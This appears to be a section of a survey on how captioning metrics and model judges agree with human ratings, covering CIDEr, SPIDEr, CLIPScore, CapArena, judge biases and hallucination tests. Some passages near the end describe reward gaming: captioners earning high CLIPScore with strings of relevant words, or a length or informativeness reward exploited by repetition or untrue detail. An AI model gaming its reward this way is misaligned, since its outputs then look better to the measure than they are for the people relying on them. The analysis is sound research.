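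It is tempting to blame reinforcement learning, since VinVL-large and Unified-VLP had both trained on CIDEr. But Up-Down had only likelihood training, and CIDEr overrated it too. (Kasai and colleagues also replaced the weakest 13% of the human captions, which widened the gap in ratings.)

CLIPScore, the CLIP similarity score, correlated better than CIDEr with the overall human ratings of individual captions (0.32 against 0.23). The advantage came from recall, where the correlation was 0.28 for CLIPScore and 0.11 for CIDEr. On precision, the half of the rating that concerns hallucination, CLIPScore did slightly worse than CIDEr (0.17 against 0.21).

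### One word in an audio caption

Audio captioning borrowed its metrics from images, and short references make them erratic. Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier (2022), in *Is My Automatic Audio Captioning System So Bad?*, give SPIDEr scores for several captions that their model considered for one AudioCaps recording:

| Caption | SPIDEr |
|---|---|
| a woman speaks and a sheep bleats | 0.190 |
| a man speaks and a sheep bleats | 0.344 |
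| a woman speaks and a goat bleats | 1.259 |

Changing "sheep" to "goat" multiplies the CIDEr score by more than six. All five references mention a goat, but four also say that the speaker is a man, so the top caption is probably wrong about the speaker. It scores highest because its last five words match those of the fifth reference, "a person speaks and a goat bleats", and CIDEr gives extra weight to rare sequences like these.

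Labbé and colleagues proposed SPIDEr-max, which scores several candidate captions and keeps the highest score. On AudioCaps, their model averaged 0.401 with one caption and 0.473 with the better of two. With five candidates, it came close to the 0.565 that human captions score. They take this as a sign that the model already produces human-like captions but fails to select them. The result also means that a captioner can raise its SPIDEr score by about 40% by changing its wording, without recognising more sounds. That would fit the audio experiments in which training raised CIDEr but did not bring captions closer in meaning to the references.

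Labbé and colleagues planned to try model-based metrics such as BERTScore and FENSE next. These should be less sensitive to a single word because they compare meanings, and "sheep" is close to "goat". But both compare text with text, so neither can be used to tell which animal is in the recording.

### What CLIPScore can and cannot detect

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) compares its metric with several collections of human ratings. On one with 17,000 expert judgements, the metric's Kendall correlation with the raters was 51.2, compared with 44.9 for SPICE and 43.9 for CIDEr, even though CLIPScore used no reference captions. Kendall correlation is the percentage of caption pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the percentage they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 51.2 means they agreed on about three pairs in four.

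CLIP's training data might have included the test images, so the researchers also tested CLIPScore on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. CLIPScore picked the caption that most of the researchers preferred for 86% of these images, compared with 72% for always picking the shorter caption. The researchers agreed with one another 93% of the time.

CLIPScore also did well on FOIL, a test that pairs a true caption with a copy in which one noun is wrong, for example "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". It scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for CIDEr with one reference caption and 90.6% for CIDEr with four.

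Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, suspected that swapped words like these are too easy to spot, so they used errors that a model had made. They collected wrong answers from a visual question answering model, then had a language model turn each question into two captions, one with the wrong answer and one with the right one. If a picture shows someone in yellow trousers beside a red car, the wrong caption might say that the trousers are red, which is plausible because something in the picture is red.

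CLIPScore failed to rank the true caption first in 46% of 38,383 such pairs, which is close to guessing. Two other reference-free metrics did no better. People chose the wrong caption in 15% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. Some of those mistakes may come from badly converted sentences, since workers rejected about 13% of the captions in a separate check.

This result matters more than the FOIL result for judging CLIPScore as a reward, because reinforcement learning compares captions that one model has sampled for the same image. These captions tend to share most of their words, and their errors are ones the model made.

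### Judging detailed captions

Most of these metrics were not designed for the paragraphs that current models write. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 human votes on pairs of detailed captions written by 14 vision-language models and by people. Graduate students judged the captions on accuracy and coverage, with strict penalties for hallucination. They were told to ignore length, except that a noticeably overlong caption should lose to a shorter one of similar quality.

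The table shows how often each method gave the same verdict as a person (one caption wins, the other wins, or a tie). It also shows how well its ranking of models matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order. The closest pairs come from models of similar quality.

| Method | Same verdict, all pairs (%) | Same verdict, closest pairs (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
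| Another annotator | 68.3 | 62.0 | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8 | 55.7 | 0.93 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5 | 52.1 | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.79 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7 | 46.0 | 0.89 |
| FLEUR | 45.8 | 41.4 | 0.39 |
| CIDEr | 38.4 | 38.7 | −0.28 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5 | 35.5 | −0.57 |

CLIPScore tended to rank the better models lower. By contrast, FLEUR, which takes its score from a vision-language model, did well on short captions, where Sarto and colleagues report that it detects 96.8% of FOIL's false nouns. Good results on ten-word captions are evidently a poor guide to how well a measure works on paragraphs.

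GPT-4o was the best automatic method, but only four points better than always choosing the longer caption. Its ranking of models is much more accurate than its individual verdicts because random mistakes average out. Suppose a model should win 60% of its comparisons and the judge gets a random quarter of them wrong. The model then appears to win $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 55\%$, which is still more than half. A consistent preference for one model's style does not average out. Cheng and colleagues found that win rates calculated from GPT-4o's verdicts were off by 4.4 points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR.

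A rank correlation of 0.93 is good enough for a leaderboard, but it is much weaker evidence that a measure will work as a reward. Training relies on individual judgements of similar captions, and on these GPT-4o matched human judgement only 55.7% of the time.

VDC-Score, a metric for video captions, resembles the question rewards. It turns a reference caption into questions and answers and has a language model check them against the new caption. On these photographs, it ranked models well but agreed with fewer individual human verdicts than caption length did.

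People do not agree perfectly on long captions. In *VELA* (2025), six participants rated long captions for descriptiveness, relevance to the image and fluency. On the first of two test sets, their average Kendall correlation with the dataset's human ratings was 55.1 for descriptiveness and 41.0 for relevance, the aspect closest to hallucination. The correlation for VELA's automatic metric was slightly higher than the participants' for descriptiveness and 6.6 points lower for relevance. On the second set, it was higher than theirs for descriptiveness and about the same for relevance.

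### Biases of the judging models

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), vision-language models tended to favour their own captions when judging, and within some model families they also favoured one another's. Supplying reference captions did not remove the bias, but combining several judges reduced it. This supports the concern about claim-based rewards that use one family of models to write, check and grade the captions. Reference captions can also make the evaluation circular, because GPT-style models often wrote the ones that language-model judges use (*CapProbe*, 2026).

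*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines a judge's length bias as its accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second has a length bias of 25 percentage points.

The paper is mainly about a related bias towards informative answers. In the original test data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. Dropping other pairs to raise that share to 50% reduced accuracy to just above chance.

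These biases affect how reliable CapArena's automatic version is, since it uses GPT-4o to compare a model's captions with those of three fixed opponents. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking. But Tang and colleagues replaced the judge with Qwen3-VL-32B and changed the opponents, so that figure doesn't apply to their results. These changes may be one reason they found that CapRL training improved captions on CapArena while Ye and colleagues found the opposite.

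### Limits of the hallucination tests

CHAIR does not need a judge model, but it depends on COCO's annotations. In Rohrbach and colleagues' experiments, every captioner except the adversarial one hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object. Some of these supposed hallucinations were probably real tables, since COCO does not label a side table as a dining table and the reference captions may not mention it. A captioner trained with 1 − CHAIRi as its reward would learn to leave such tables out.

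ALOHa, a newer metric that Sarto and colleagues describe, removes the limit of 80 kinds of object. A language model lists the objects in the caption, and the program pairs them one to one with the objects closest in meaning from the references or a detector. An object with no close match is a likely hallucination. The metric still depends on a complete list of what is in the picture, and it could miss errors that confuse similar objects, such as a goat and a sheep.

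Yes/no tests such as POPE also need an answer key based on object annotations. If a share $e$ of the key is wrong, a model that is right with probability $a$ scores

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e$$

when its mistakes have nothing to do with the errors in the key. With 5% of the key wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. The distortion is worse if annotators tend to miss small objects, because a model that also misses them can then outscore one that sees them.

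A good POPE score is also weak evidence of good free descriptions. Cheng and colleagues found that POPE did not distinguish between models whose detailed captions differed in quality. As the blank-image tests showed for other benchmarks, a model can answer correctly without using the picture, for example by guessing that a kitchen has a sink.

### Why agreement can break down during training

Caption length is the simplest example of the problem. In CapArena, human annotators usually prefer the longer caption, presumably because models that recognise more in an image also write more. But if a developer rewarded length, the captioner could raise its reward by repeating itself, and length would no longer indicate quality.

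Hessel and colleagues suggested using CLIPScore as a reward because it agreed with human raters. But nearly all the captions in their tests were proper sentences, so the tests showed little about how it scores ungrammatical text. Ahmadi and Agrawal later confirmed that CLIPScore is largely insensitive to sentence structure. The captioner trained on it in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* could therefore earn a high reward with strings of relevant words. A CLIP model matched these strings to the right image more often than it did the human references.

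The figures on informativeness bias allow a rough estimate of how quickly a judge can fail. Let $m$ be the share of pairs in which the more informative answer is misleading, $a$ the judge's accuracy on the other pairs and $b$ its accuracy on the misleading ones. Overall accuracy is

$$(1-m)\,a + m\,b$$

Suppose the judge is right 65% of the time at $m = 0.32$ and 52% at $m = 0.5$, in line with the published description. Then $a$ is about 88% and $b$ about 16%. A model trained on this judge's verdicts is rewarded for adding detail, whether or not the detail is true, which would tend to raise $m$. At $m = 0.7$, the judge would be right only 38% of the time, and following its verdicts would make the answers worse. The researchers changed $m$ by selecting pairs, not by training a model, so this example illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast.

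The best direct evidence on agreement with human judgement comes from audio. After Hegde and colleagues trained a captioner on their reward model, the reward model scored the new captions as better more often than listeners did. There is no equally direct test for detailed image captions. CapArena's votes date from October 2024 to February 2025, before the question rewards and claim-based rewards appeared, so nobody has shown that its automatic judge still matches human judgement of captioners trained with those rewards.

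### Whether people prefer correct or complete captions

Agreement with human judgement also depends on who the judges are and what researchers ask them. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a film-description competition in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. They also cite a 2017 study by MacLeod and colleagues of how blind and visually impaired people respond to automatic captions of social media images, in which some participants valued correctness more and others coverage. So the evidence does not support a general rule that blind users prefer short, safe captions.

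Many evaluations leave out people who cannot see the images. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore agreed fairly well with ratings of image descriptions on Twitter (a Kendall correlation of 48.4), but the raters were sighted experts who estimated how useful each description would be to someone who could not see the picture. Agreement also depends on the caption's purpose. When other raters chose the more engaging of two captions, they preferred one written in a given personality to a plain description 65% of the time, but CLIPScore gave the plain description the higher score 80% of the time.

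CapArena's annotators were instructed to penalise hallucination strictly, so their votes cannot show how much weight people would give to accuracy without that instruction. Kasai and colleagues decided in advance to weight precision and recall equally. For a photograph of a bride and groom cutting their cake, "A person cutting a wedding cake with a knife" got 3 for precision and 5 for recall, while "A couple of cakes on a table with a knife" got 5 and 3. Both captions therefore scored 4 overall, although the first gets the number of people wrong and the second leaves out the wedding.
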